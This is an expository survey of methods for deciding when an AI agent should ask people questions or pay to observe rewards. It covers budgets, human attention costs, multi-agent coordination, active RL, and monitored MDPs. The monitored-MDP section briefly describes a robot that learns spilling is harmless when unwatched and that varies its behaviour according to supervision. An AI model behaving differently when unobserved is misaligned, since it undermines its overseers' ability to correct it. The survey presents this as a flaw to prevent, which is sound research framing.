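Min and colleagues tried different values of r until the expected number of requests matched the budget. Each attempt took only minutes because they reused existing data and did not retrain the agent. In some tests, agents that asked for help about once per task performed about as well as agents that received it at every step, or about eight times per task. A simpler rule, asking whenever success looked unlikely, worked poorly because help improved the situation only briefly before the weaker model took over and made it worse, which led the agent to ask again.

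### When one price is not enough

Suppose the robot with three rugs may ask 1.5 questions on average. It asks one question if the price is slightly above 1.4 and two if the price is slightly below. At exactly 1.4, both choices have a net value of 0.7. The best policy under the cap always asks about the rug whose answer is worth most and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to ask about the next one. The answers are worth a total of 2.8 on average.

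The right price alone does not produce this policy. At a price of 1.4, the coin toss and asking two questions every time give the agent the same return, but asking two questions every time would break the cap. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that even the best price, or multiplier, does not turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one, because policies that tie at that price can differ in whether they meet the constraint.

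However, an agent needs very little randomness. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) studied a system with finitely many states and a limit on the long-run average cost. Under mild conditions, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* extends this to K limits, where an agent needs to randomise in at most K states.

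A learning algorithm that adjusts the price during training can also fail to settle. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state and two actions. When the price changes more slowly than the policy, the policy keeps swinging from one extreme to the other. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) instead makes the current price, or multiplier, part of the agent's state and keeps updating it while the agent is in use. In the rug example, the price would rise after a run with two questions and fall after a run with one, so the robot could stay within its average limit without tossing a coin.

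Ties matter less when there are many cases with slightly different values. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) study a system that makes separate predictions, such as how urgently each patient in an emergency room needs care. It can predict from its own data or first ask an expert for more information, but on average it may ask in at most a fraction β of cases. For fixed predictors, the optimal rule is to ask when the expected reduction in error exceeds a threshold, which is the larger of zero and the (1 − β) quantile of that reduction. With β = 0.2, the system asks about the fifth of cases where it expects the expert to help most, or fewer if it expects the expert to help in less than a fifth of cases.

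The theorem assumes that the reduction in error varies continuously. If the three rug values were equally common and β were 0.5, the threshold would be 1.4. The robot would then ask only about the rugs worth 2.1, which are a third of all cases, and part of the budget would go unused. The rule also treats each case separately, but an answer the robot gets in one room may be useful in the next.

When questions are valuable only in combination, a hard cap on them may not correspond to any price. Suppose a short route crosses two rugs, and the robot thinks each has an even chance of suffering harm worth 10. Learning that one rug is harmless doesn't change the robot's choice, because the expected harm to the other still lowers the short route's value from 10 to 5, below the long route's 7. Both answers together are worth 0.75, since there is a one-in-four chance that both rugs are harmless and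 the robot gains 3. The robot needs the second answer only if the first rug turns out to be harmless, so it asks 1.5 questions on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile at any price below 0.5 per question, but a robot that values questions one at a time would never ask the first.

If there is also a separate rug whose answer is worth 0.3, a robot with a hard cap of one question should ask about that rug. No price produces this behaviour, because the robot asks about both the pair and the separate rug when the price is below 0.3, only about the pair between 0.3 and 0.5, and about nothing above 0.5. Under an expected cap of one question, the best plan is to investigate the pair in two runs out of three, for an average value of 0.5. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which prices several budgets at once, warns that if the conditions for the Lagrangian method fail, the designer must check separately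 whether the resulting policy stays within each budget.

### Hard caps and the remaining budget

A cap on the expected number of questions allows an agent to ask six in one run if it asks none in the next two. A person who has time for two questions a day may not be able to answer six in one day. A hard cap prevents this, but the agent has to track how many questions it has left, because the same uncertainty may justify using the last question near the end of a task but not at the start.

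The standard solution is to add the remaining budget b to the state, so that the agent acts on (s, b) instead of s alone. Each query reduces b by 1. If W(s, b) is the best expected return from state s with b queries left, a query that affects only the present decision is worth making when its value exceeds

W(s′, b) − W(s′, b − 1),

where s′ is the next state. This difference is what the agent loses later by having one query fewer. It acts as a price, but one that changes as the task goes on.

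Suppose the robot enters three rooms in turn and may ask only one question. In each room, the answer is equally likely to be worth 2.1, 1.4 or 0.5, and the robot learns the value only when it enters. If it still has its question in the last room, it should use it, for an average value of 1.33. In the second room, it should therefore ask only if the answer is worth more than 1.33. Entering the second room with the question unused is worth (2.1 + 1.4 + 1.33)/3 = 1.61 on average, so in the first room the robot should ask only if the answer is worth 2.1.

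The value of saving the question for a later rug therefore falls from 1.61 to 1.33 and then to zero. The plan yields 1.77 on average, compared with 1.69 for the best fixed threshold, which is to ask about the first rug worth at least 1.4.

Recent language-model agents use the same construction for other resources. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), an agent that answers questions with a search engine bases its actions on the text it has gathered and the number of searches left. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) include the total and remaining budget in the agent's input at every turn. Because a single cap on expected spending across many tasks lets a policy exceed tight budgets and compensate by underspending generous ones, they learn a separate price for each budget.

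Lamb and colleagues compared ways of teaching agents to respect a budget of steps, tokens or calls to other software. They measured how far each method fell, on average, below the best method at the same budget, in percentage points of success within budget. Stopping every training run at the limit left a gap of 7.6. Letting runs continue but giving them no reward if they went over budget reduced the gap to 3.3, because the agent could still learn from what happened after the limit. A penalty for every unit used left a gap of 3.8. Combining a learned penalty for exceeding the budget with a penalty for the size of the excess left the smallest gap, 2.9. They used one random seed per setting, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. None of the budgets concerned human attention, but the result for stopped runs suggests that agents that will face a hard cap in use need not be trained under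 one.

### What one question costs

Both c and B count every question equally, although some questions take more effort to answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two customer-service agents that each ask one question. One asks the customer to confirm their only order, which it could have looked up. The other proposes a replacement product, which only the customer can approve.

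One measure of attention counts 1 unit for each question, up to 1 more if it is hard to read, and up to 1 more if it is avoidable. A language model assigns the two additional amounts. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the measure 75 percent of the time, so the additional amounts capture differences in effort that a simple count misses.

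Across eight language models and four types of customer-service task, hard caps of one to three questions reduced this attention cost by 36 to 73 percent. The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the task reward they earned without a cap. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a break-even price, the reward lost through the cap divided by the attention saved. A customer who values a unit of attention above this price should prefer the cap. Simulated customers answered the questions in these tests, so the results do not show how real customers would react to interruptions.

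### When one agent should stop searching and ask

An agent that asks a question also has to wait if the person is busy, and its question delays everyone else who is waiting for that person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. In its running example, a manager has several AI agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, and can look for it in past orders or ask the manager. It may also have work that does not depend on the answer, such as comparing prices.

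Time passes in periods. In each period an agent can search or work, but not both. The manager is available with probability a and answers at most one question per period. The model has four charges:

- a delay weight w for every period in which the task is unfinished;
- a search cost σ for every search;
- a submission fee κ for interrupting the manager with a question;
- an answer fee η for the manager's time in replying.

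(Here c is the query cost, though Wang and colleagues use it for the search cost.) Separating κ from η matters because an agent can keep searching after it asks. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw its question and incur κ but not η.

Unlike the robot with the rug, these agents cannot act on a guess. A task ends only when its agent has the requirement, so the agent has to decide whether to look for it or ask, and when, but not whether it is worth having.

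Each failed search makes success less likely next time, because it is evidence that the records do not contain the requirement. Let p be the probability that they do, and α the chance that one search finds it if so. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. The probability that the next search succeeds falls to 0.21 after one failure and 0.04 after four.

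When an agent has no other work, Wang and colleagues prove that two thresholds on the number of failures describe an optimal policy. One determines when to ask, and the other determines when to stop searching after asking. While the question is pending and the manager is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

q(k)(η + w/a) > σ.

A successful search saves the answer fee and an expected wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the agent keeps searching until it has failed five times. The submission fee does not affect this choice because the agent has already incurred it, but it does affect the decision to ask. The agent asks immediately if κ is at most 1.5, after one failure if κ is 3, and after six failures if κ is 60.

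### Why a busy agent may ask earlier

Wang and colleagues show that having other useful work to do can lead an agent to ask its question sooner. In their example, w, κ and η are all 1, σ is 0.1, and both a and p are 0.5. A single search settles whether the records contain the requirement. The expected total costs are as follows.

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
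| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search first. If the search fails, the agent incurs fees of 2 and an expected two periods of delay, so the expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. An agent with one period of work left should ask first, because searching would postpone that work. If the manager is available, the agent works while the answer arrives and finishes in that period. If the manager is unavailable, the agent searches and withdraws the question if the search succeeds.

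The busier agent also takes up more of the manager's time, because the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Without the option to withdraw a question, the busy agent would search first, so this option also increases the number of answers while lowering the total cost. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of work also raised the expected number of answers in at least 88 percent of the settings they examined, and the option to withdraw raised it in 19 to 40 percent. A low number of questions is therefore not enough to show that an agent uses human attention well.

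### Why a ranking fails when agents share a person

When several agents have questions for one person, each question can be given an urgency score, and the person can answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal if it is calculated only from that question's task and the person's availability and answer fee. Their example has three tasks and a person who is always available. Task A has a delay weight of 4 and a 75 percent chance that a search will succeed. Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10 percent chance. Task C has a weight of 0.5, and only the person can resolve it.

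| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only tasks A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, which is more urgent. When task C is also waiting, the person should answer B and let A's agent search, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each task alone would rank them the same way both times and get one case wrong.

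Solving the whole problem exactly takes too long for large groups of tasks, because the number of possible states grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves exactly only problems with one or two tasks. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had its own person, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest cost of tasks i and j when they share one. The price of sharing is

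Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ.

For example, suppose two tasks have no work left, only the person can resolve them, and the person is available half the time. If the tasks have delay weights of 4 and 1, the person should answer the one with weight 4 first. The other then waits two more periods on average, so the price is 2 × 1 = 2.

The policy estimates the future cost of a group by adding up its single-task costs and pairwise prices. In each period it chooses which question to submit, which to answer, and which agents should search or work, so as to minimize the sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. It then observes the result and repeats. In effect, each question has its own price, which depends on who else is waiting.

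The policy is optimal when at most two requirements remain unresolved. When no search can succeed any more, so the person must answer everything, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum. Wang and colleagues have no such general guarantee for cases where searching is still useful. They give a bound that can be calculated for each of those cases, but calculating it takes about as much work as solving the case exactly.

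Looking only at pairs can also hide a bottleneck. If all the tasks still have plenty of work, the person may be able to answer any two questions in time but not all of them. Every pairwise price is then zero, so asking now and asking later tie. Wang and colleagues break such ties in favour of answering a question. Breaking them in favour of waiting raised the largest gap to the optimal cost in their tests from 1.9 to 15.2 percent.

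### How well pairwise prices work

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, small enough to compute the optimum. On average, the policy cost 0.07 percent more than the optimum. It cost 18 percent less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29 percent less than searching once and then asking, and 31 percent less than asking in random order.

Most of this advantage comes from weighing a search against a question, which the common rules never did, rather than from coordination. A version of the policy that ignores the other tasks when estimating future costs was 1.24 percent above the optimum on average. Pairwise prices saved a further 1.1 percent on average and up to 17 percent in individual cases. In a separate set of simulations, their advantage grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48.

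In a case study, the language model gpt-6.1-sol carried out groups of four purchasing tasks. It had to extract prices, calculate costs, search documents, some of which were misleading, and choose a supplier. A script played the person. The model made all 640 supplier choices correctly, and the policies differed only in when the agents searched, worked or asked.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, but it tied with two other policies when the person was always available and searching had a high cost. The best plan in that setting was simply to ask. The policy helped most when the person was available a quarter of the time and each search cost 1.5. A search had a 24 percent chance of saving an answer fee of 0.5 and an average of four periods of delay, so its expected benefit to a single agent was about 1.1, less than its cost. But a successful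 search also freed the person for the other agents, so the policy searched 3.6 times per group and asked 3 questions instead of 4. It saved an average of 11 percent compared with the version that ignores other tasks. There were only ten groups per setting and the savings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, but the model predicted a similar saving of 9 percent.

These results depend on two strong assumptions: every answer and every successful search is correct, and the controller has the correct values of p, α and a. Wang and colleagues tested the second assumption by giving the policy wrong values. Its average gap to the optimum stayed below 0.8 percent, but the worst case reached 10 percent. With the person's availability set 0.2 too low, the policy did worse than the version that ignores other tasks. They did not test wrong answers. The model also assumes that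 each agent has identified which requirement it lacks, but an agent with a partially specified reward may not detect that anything is missing.

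## Paying to observe the reward

The purchasing agents in the last example each needed one fact and used it once. A reinforcement learning agent usually repeats its task, so one answer can improve every later attempt. This can make even an expensive question worth asking.

Suppose the robot from the rug example crosses the same room n times, and one question still tells it for certain whether the rug matters. The answer raises its expected return from 8 to 9.4 in every run, so it is worth 1.4n in total. At a query cost of 10, the robot should ask only if it will make at least eight runs, because the answer is worth 9.8 over seven runs and 11.2 over eight. If each run instead counts for 0.85 times as much as the one before, the answer is worth at most 1.4/(1 − 0.85) = 9.3, however many runs follow, and the robot should never ask.

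Krueger and colleagues study a stricter version of this problem, called active reinforcement learning. The agent can pay c to see a hidden reward, but only for the action it is taking now. The robot therefore has to cross the rug to find out the reward for crossing. It learns this too late to improve that run, so it needs nine runs instead of eight. The restriction makes sense if a person can see features of the situation that the agent's description leaves out, because the agent could not then describe the situation to ask about it in advance.

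### Bandits with a price on every observation

The simplest case is a bandit, a problem with a single state and K actions, or "arms", named after slot machines. Arm i gives a random reward whose mean, μᵢ, the agent does not know. Over n rounds, the regret is

Regretₙ = E[ Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ],

where μ* is the mean of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark is an agent that always picks the best arm and never pays.

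Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a trial of two cheap treatments where each doctor's evaluation costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. The researchers cannot use an ordinary bandit algorithm to decide whether to continue, because its calculation does not include the £5,000.

The price also changes how fast regret grows. Telling apart two arms whose means differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse arm loses Δ, so finding the better arm adds about 1/Δ to the regret. Never finding it could add nΔ. Regret is largest when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, where it is about √n.

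When every observation costs c, finding the better of two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ costs about c/Δ², because it takes about 1/Δ² observations and the agent pays c for each, however similar the arms are. Playing the worse arm for all n rounds loses nΔ. These two losses are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret is then about c^(1/3)n^(2/3). With a million rounds and c = 1, worst-case regret is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 when observations are free (ignoring constant factors). The agent pays for observations in about 10,000 rounds, or 1 percent of them.

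Krueger and colleagues take these rates from the theory of partial monitoring, which covers problems where an agent's feedback may differ from its payoff. Problems in that theory are classed as "easy" if their worst-case regret is of order √n, "hard" if it is of order n^(2/3), and "hopeless" if it is of order n. A price on observations moves a bandit from easy to hard. The classes describe only how regret grows with n, so an algorithm that ignores the size of c can achieve the best rate and still pay far too much in a trial of a few hundred patients.

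The best strategy in a bandit is to pay for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If the agent declines to pay in one round, it starts the next with the same information and one fewer round to use it, so an observation that was not worth c before is still not worth c. This argument depends on every round being alike. The robot that had one question for three rooms could sensibly skip the first room and ask in the second, because the rooms were different.

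### Why familiar exploration rules never ask

Schulze and Evans show that the most common rules for exploration fail when an agent must pay to see rewards. They fail for much the same reason. Paying a cost c to see an action's reward doesn't change the reward, so the return is exactly c lower than it would be for the same action without paying.

- Under optimism, the agent assumes that uncertain rewards are as high as they plausibly could be, and plans as if this were known. An agent that knows the rewards has no reason to pay to see them, so it never does.
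- Under Thompson sampling, the agent draws one reward function at random from its belief and plans as if that were true. It has no reason to pay either.
- An agent that learns the value of each action by trial and error finds that paying always lowers the return by c. It learns to stop paying, even if it needs many more observations.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an optimistic agent corrects its mistakes because it observes a reward lower than it expected. When the agent can choose not to observe the reward, it can repeat the same bad action forever.

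Calculating the value of one more observation can fail too, as it did for the route that crossed two rugs. If an answer about a single rug is right only 60 percent of the time, one report of harm raises the probability of harm only to 0.27. The robot should still cross, so the answer is also worth nothing on its own.

If errors are independent, two reports of harm raise the probability to 0.36, and the robot should then go round. Both answers report harm 20 percent of the time, and going round then gains 0.6 per run, so the pair of answers is worth 0.12 per run, or 12 over 100 runs. If each answer costs 1 and the robot asks for the second only when the first reports harm, the average cost is 1.44, so asking is worthwhile. But an agent that values one answer at a time gives the first answer a value of zero, even over 100 runs, and never asks.

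Calculating the value of every possible series of observations would avoid this error, but it takes too long. For K arms that each either give a reward or don't, Krueger and colleagues estimate that an agent would have to consider on the order of n^(2K) situations over n rounds. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 10¹⁶. The agent also can't score each arm separately and choose the highest, because the right choice between two arms can depend on a third.

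### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut, which they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates m, the number of observations in a row that would bring the second-best arm's estimated mean level with the best arm's. It also estimates L, the expected regret from choosing the present favourite in every remaining round. The agent pays to see the reward as long as

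c·m < α·L,

where α is a setting that the designer chooses. Once the condition fails, the agent stays with its favourite and never pays again.

In the example with unreliable answers, two reports of harm would change the robot's decision, so m = 2. Crossing has an expected regret of 1.4 per run. With c = 1 and α = 1, the robot would start asking with only two runs left, since 2 is less than 2.8, although the pair of answers would then be worth 0.24. The rule makes the robot ask too readily here because L is the value of knowing the truth, and two unreliable answers provide only a little of that value. A smaller α would correct for this, but the right α depends on how noisy the answers are.

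Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best competing method, but its performance suffered less when the cost changed. Two of the competing methods ignored the cost and sometimes did badly as a result. In a bandit with six arms and c = 2, the heuristic had slightly lower regret than stopping after a fixed number of rounds, and its results depended much less on choosing the right setting.

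### Rewards that no choice can change

In a Markov decision process with several states, the agent also has to decide where to pay. Some rewards are useless to know. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for reaching it adds the same amount to every policy. Krueger and colleagues conclude that an agent should never pay to see the reward in states that every policy visits. (This assumes that the reward there reveals nothing about rewards elsewhere. A rug in a hallway that the robot cannot avoid may still be informative about a similar rug in the next room.)

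To work out which rewards are useful to observe, the agent has to know which states it can avoid. It can learn this without paying, since it sees which state follows each action even when the reward is hidden. So it may be best to explore the environment first and pay to observe rewards later.

Krueger and colleagues turn this into a rule for how many times to pay for each state and action:

N(s, a) = k·E·VOI / c.

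Here E is the number of episodes left (not an expectation), k controls how readily the agent asks, and VOI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing the reward R(s, a). The estimate compares the best policy for an agent that knows R(s, a) with the best policy for one that doesn't, averaged over the agent's belief. In an unavoidable state, both agents choose the same policy, so VOI and N are zero.

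For the rug at c = 10 and k = 1, the rule gives N = 0.98 with seven runs left and 1.12 with eight, which agrees with the earlier calculation. With 100 runs left it gives 14, although one observation would be enough. The formula uses the value of knowing a reward perfectly and ignores both how much each observation adds and the cost of reaching a state that is out of the way.

Another approach that was tested is to choose N by simulation. The agent draws possible environments from its belief, tries several values of N in each, and applies the value with the best average return to every state and action. It can repeat this before each episode, so that N falls as time runs out.

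Krueger and colleagues compared these methods over 4,096 episodes, with query costs of 1 and 10, in three small environments. The first was a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. The second, the "long Y", was a corridor that forked just before its end, so only the last two states were worth querying. The third was a four-by-four grid with rewards along the diagonal.

The value-of-information rule did better in the long Y because it did not waste queries on the corridor. Simulation did better in the chain, and the grid gave similar results. The value-of-information agents earned more reward in the chain but lost the advantage by querying too often. They also made relatively few queries in the early episodes, when they had the most time left to use the answers. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to basing estimates on too few sampled environments, since a reward that is worth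 knowing on average may not matter in most of them.

When observing the reward cost 10, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain. Its initial belief was optimistic, and the task was hard enough that paying for information brought little benefit. The experiments show that where and when an agent asks can matter, but they were small, and Krueger and colleagues do not present them as a rigorous ranking of the methods.

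### Planning over beliefs

Schulze and Evans add the agent's belief to the state, so the agent acts on a pair (s, b), where s is the original state and b is its current belief about rewards and transitions. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Each ordinary action appears in it twice, once with payment to observe the reward and once without. If the agent pays, it uses the observed reward to update b. If it doesn't, it can still update b from what it learns about transitions, but not from the hidden reward.

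In the rug example, b is the probability of harm. Paying to see the reward for one crossing moves b from 0.2 to either 0 or 1, and the robot uses the result to choose its route in every later run. An optimal plan in the enlarged problem counts these later gains, so a robot following it pays to see the reward exactly when doing so is worthwhile. Such a plan is hard to find because the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly.

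Schulze and Evans started with BAMCP, an existing algorithm that estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. In theory, it finds the optimal plan if it runs enough simulations, but in practice it rarely queried the reward. BAMCP searches only part of each simulated future carefully and completes the rest with a quick rule that learns only from real observations. At first there are none, so a simulated query doesn't lead to better actions and querying appears worthless. The agent therefore never collects the observations that would improve the rule.

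Their version, BAMCP++, avoids this problem by letting the quick rule also learn from the simulated answers. It averages several simulations before deciding which actions to explore further, so it is less likely to rule out paying because of an unlucky early estimate.

The first test compared BAMCP and BAMCP++ on two arms that gave a reward 20 and 80 percent of the time, with c = 0.5 and up to 40 rounds. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to the return of an agent that knows the best arm and pays for three observations.

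With 12 rounds, BAMCP++ failed to ask when it should have. Asking is worthwhile in such a short task only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures contain mistakes. Even with 15 rounds, the algorithm still rated asking as the worse option after 100,000 simulations.

The next tests used two small environments, each with a single choice between two actions. In Late Fork, the choice comes at the end of a fixed path, so only the rewards at the fork are worth seeing. In Early Fork, the choice comes at the start and determines every later reward, so all the rewards are worth seeing. In a small version of Late Fork, BAMCP++ asked to see the reward at the fork with some probability and never asked on the path. The pattern of asking for a while and then stopping for good therefore holds within each state, but not necessarily from one step to the next.

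Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with the mind-changing rule and with a simpler rule, under which the agent pays to observe the reward the first N times it tries each action in each state. The table gives average returns for some of their tests. "Random" is a set of 25 random environments with five states and three actions, and the fork environments differ in path length.

| Environment | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing rule | First N tries |
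|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork (length 4), 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork (length 4), 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Early Fork (length 5), 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork (length 5), 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best in the random environments and in every fork test with 30 episodes. With 50 episodes, paying for the first N tries did better each time. A longer task should favour careful planning, since information is useful for longer, but Schulze and Evans gave BAMCP++ the same number of simulations for a much larger search. The tests were also easy for the simple rule because all the rewards were about equally noisy. If some rewards were far noisier than others, no single N would suit them all.

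### Choosing the question that separates two policies

An agent that can ask about states it isn't in has more questions to choose from. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) assume that acting takes few resources and that an expert can rate any state or compare two pieces of behaviour. They aim to learn a good policy with as few questions as possible.

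In the introductory example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It can take only four steps, and just two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to know only how the person rates the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods. Like an unavoidable state, the cherry isn't worth asking about because the robot passes it on either route.

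The method repeats these steps.

1. It draws several reward functions from its belief and finds a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce this uncertainty most.
4. It updates its belief with the answer.

The return of a policy π is a weighted sum of rewards, f^π · r, where r lists the reward of every state and f^π lists how often the policy visits each one, with later visits discounted. The difference between two policies' returns is therefore (f^π₁ − f^π₂) · r. A state that both policies visit equally often has zero weight, so its reward doesn't affect the comparison. Lindner and colleagues can calculate the remaining uncertainty exactly for each possible question when the belief about rewards is Gaussian.

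Thompson sampling fails as a way to decide whether to pay to observe the reward, but it is useful here because it only generates the candidates in the first step. A separate calculation then chooses which question to ask.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the method's regret was 2.4 with a swimming robot and 2.2 with a four-legged one. Choosing clips at random gave regrets of 11.8 and 15, and choosing the clips most informative about the whole reward function did no better than random choice. The method found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

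These gains require a lot of computing. A run with the swimming robot took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the other methods. Calculating the candidates only once cut this to 20 hours but raised the regret from 2.4 to 7.6. The advantage was smaller in other tasks. In a driving task, the method was only slightly better than reducing uncertainty about the reward. Across eight standard movement tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few. A program answered all the questions using a known reward function.

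The method selects the best next question but does not compare its value with c. In the largest experiments, Lindner and colleagues set a schedule of questions in advance. They also warn that the learned reward may not transfer well to a new environment, because the method is designed to ignore rewards that make no difference in the current one. If somebody later moved the pear to within four steps, the robot would have learned nothing about the pear's reward.

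### When seeing the reward depends on a monitor

In active reinforcement learning, payment always works. In practice, the person may be out, a sensor may cover only part of a house, or the agent may have to go somewhere to get feedback. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, represent this by adding a second process, the monitor, to the ordinary environment. The monitor has five parts:

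- a state, such as whether the owner is at home;
- actions, such as calling the owner or switching on a camera;
- a transition rule, which gives the next monitor state from the present states and actions of both the monitor and the environment;
- a reward, rᵐ, which is negative if monitoring has a cost;
- a monitor function, which determines what the agent sees in place of the environment's reward, rᵉ.

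The monitor function returns either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning that the agent sees no reward. The agent tries to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹(rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ) ],

which includes every environment reward, seen or unseen. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has one state and two actions, "ask" and "don't ask", with monitor rewards of −c and 0.

Parisi and colleagues use the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is away to show why ⊥ must not count as zero. If the robot treats the missing feedback as zero, it learns that spilling is harmless when nobody is watching. The owner cannot reliably correct this later, since the water may dry before they find it.

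Keeping the two processes separate prevents the mistake, because the monitor can change what the agent sees but not the environment's reward. A robot that learns from its owner's reaction that spilling is bad can use that knowledge when the owner is out. The robot can also plan around supervision, for example by trying unfamiliar actions when the owner is home and sticking to familiar ones otherwise.

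### Exploring when rewards may stay hidden

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how an optimistic agent gets stuck. A corridor has a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end, and the agent sees a coin's value only after paying to press a button. At first the agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable. It walks to the nearer one without pressing the button and sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate. It then does the same in every episode.

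Their solution separates exploring from earning reward. At time t, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried the fewest times, N. If (log t)/N is above a threshold, it heads for that state to try that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return. These pairs include the monitor's states and actions, so the agent will eventually press the button even if the estimated return of doing so is low.

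The agent finds its way by learning a separate set of values for each destination, in which the only reward is 1 for arriving. It can always see this reward, so these values improve even while the real rewards are hidden. Because log t grows slowly, the share of time the agent spends exploring falls towards zero, but it still tries every combination infinitely often.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy under three main assumptions. The agent must be able to reach any situation from any other. Every environment reward must be visible under some circumstances. The monitor must be truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing.

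The experiments used five monitors. One randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time. To see rewards under the other four, the agent had to ask, press a button, find whichever expert was available, or complete a sequence of actions, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. The method was the only one of six to find the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. The optimistic agent failed even when the monitor only hid rewards at random.

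These scores measure the learned policy and exclude what the agent paid for monitoring while learning. In active reinforcement learning, by contrast, every payment counts towards regret. An agent that tries everything equally often will also pay to see rewards in states it cannot avoid, whereas an agent following Krueger and colleagues' rule would not. The method suits a training period in which monitoring is affordable, but it does not minimise the number of questions.

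### Rewards that the agent can never see

If some rewards can never be observed, the agent may be unable to find out which policy is best. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) classify problems by the set of reward functions that the agent could not tell apart however long it explored. A problem is solvable if one policy is optimal for all of them and unsolvable if no policy is. It is hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of them, as happens when the agent never sees any reward.

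For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues look for the policy that does best when every reward that can never be seen takes its lowest possible value. If the robot could never learn what crossing the rug is worth, and the value might be anything from 0 to 10, it would assume 0 and go round for 7. The robot with a belief of 0.2 would cross. (This policy maximises the worst-case return, which is not the same as minimising the worst-case regret.)

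Such pessimism discourages the agent from looking for observable rewards it hasn't seen yet. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two types of episode. In some, the agent tries to get as much reward as possible, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and the lowest possible value for rewards it has never seen. In others, it tries only to see new rewards.

In the second type of episode, the agent estimates the probability that another attempt will reveal a missing reward. After n failed attempts, it uses 1 − e^(−β/n) as an upper limit on this probability, where β sets how cautious the limit is. With β = 3, the limit is 95 percent after one failure, 26 percent after ten and 3 percent after 100, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear.

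Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first limit on how long learning takes in a monitored problem. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best worst-case value at all but about

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the longest possible episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability that the monitor reveals a reward. If a person answers 5 percent of the time instead of always, the limit becomes 20 times as high. They also show, for a simpler bandit problem, that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence on ρ. The formula is of little use for planning an actual experiment, since (1 − γ)⁵ is one ten-billionth at γ = 0.99, and they tuned the settings by hand for each environment.

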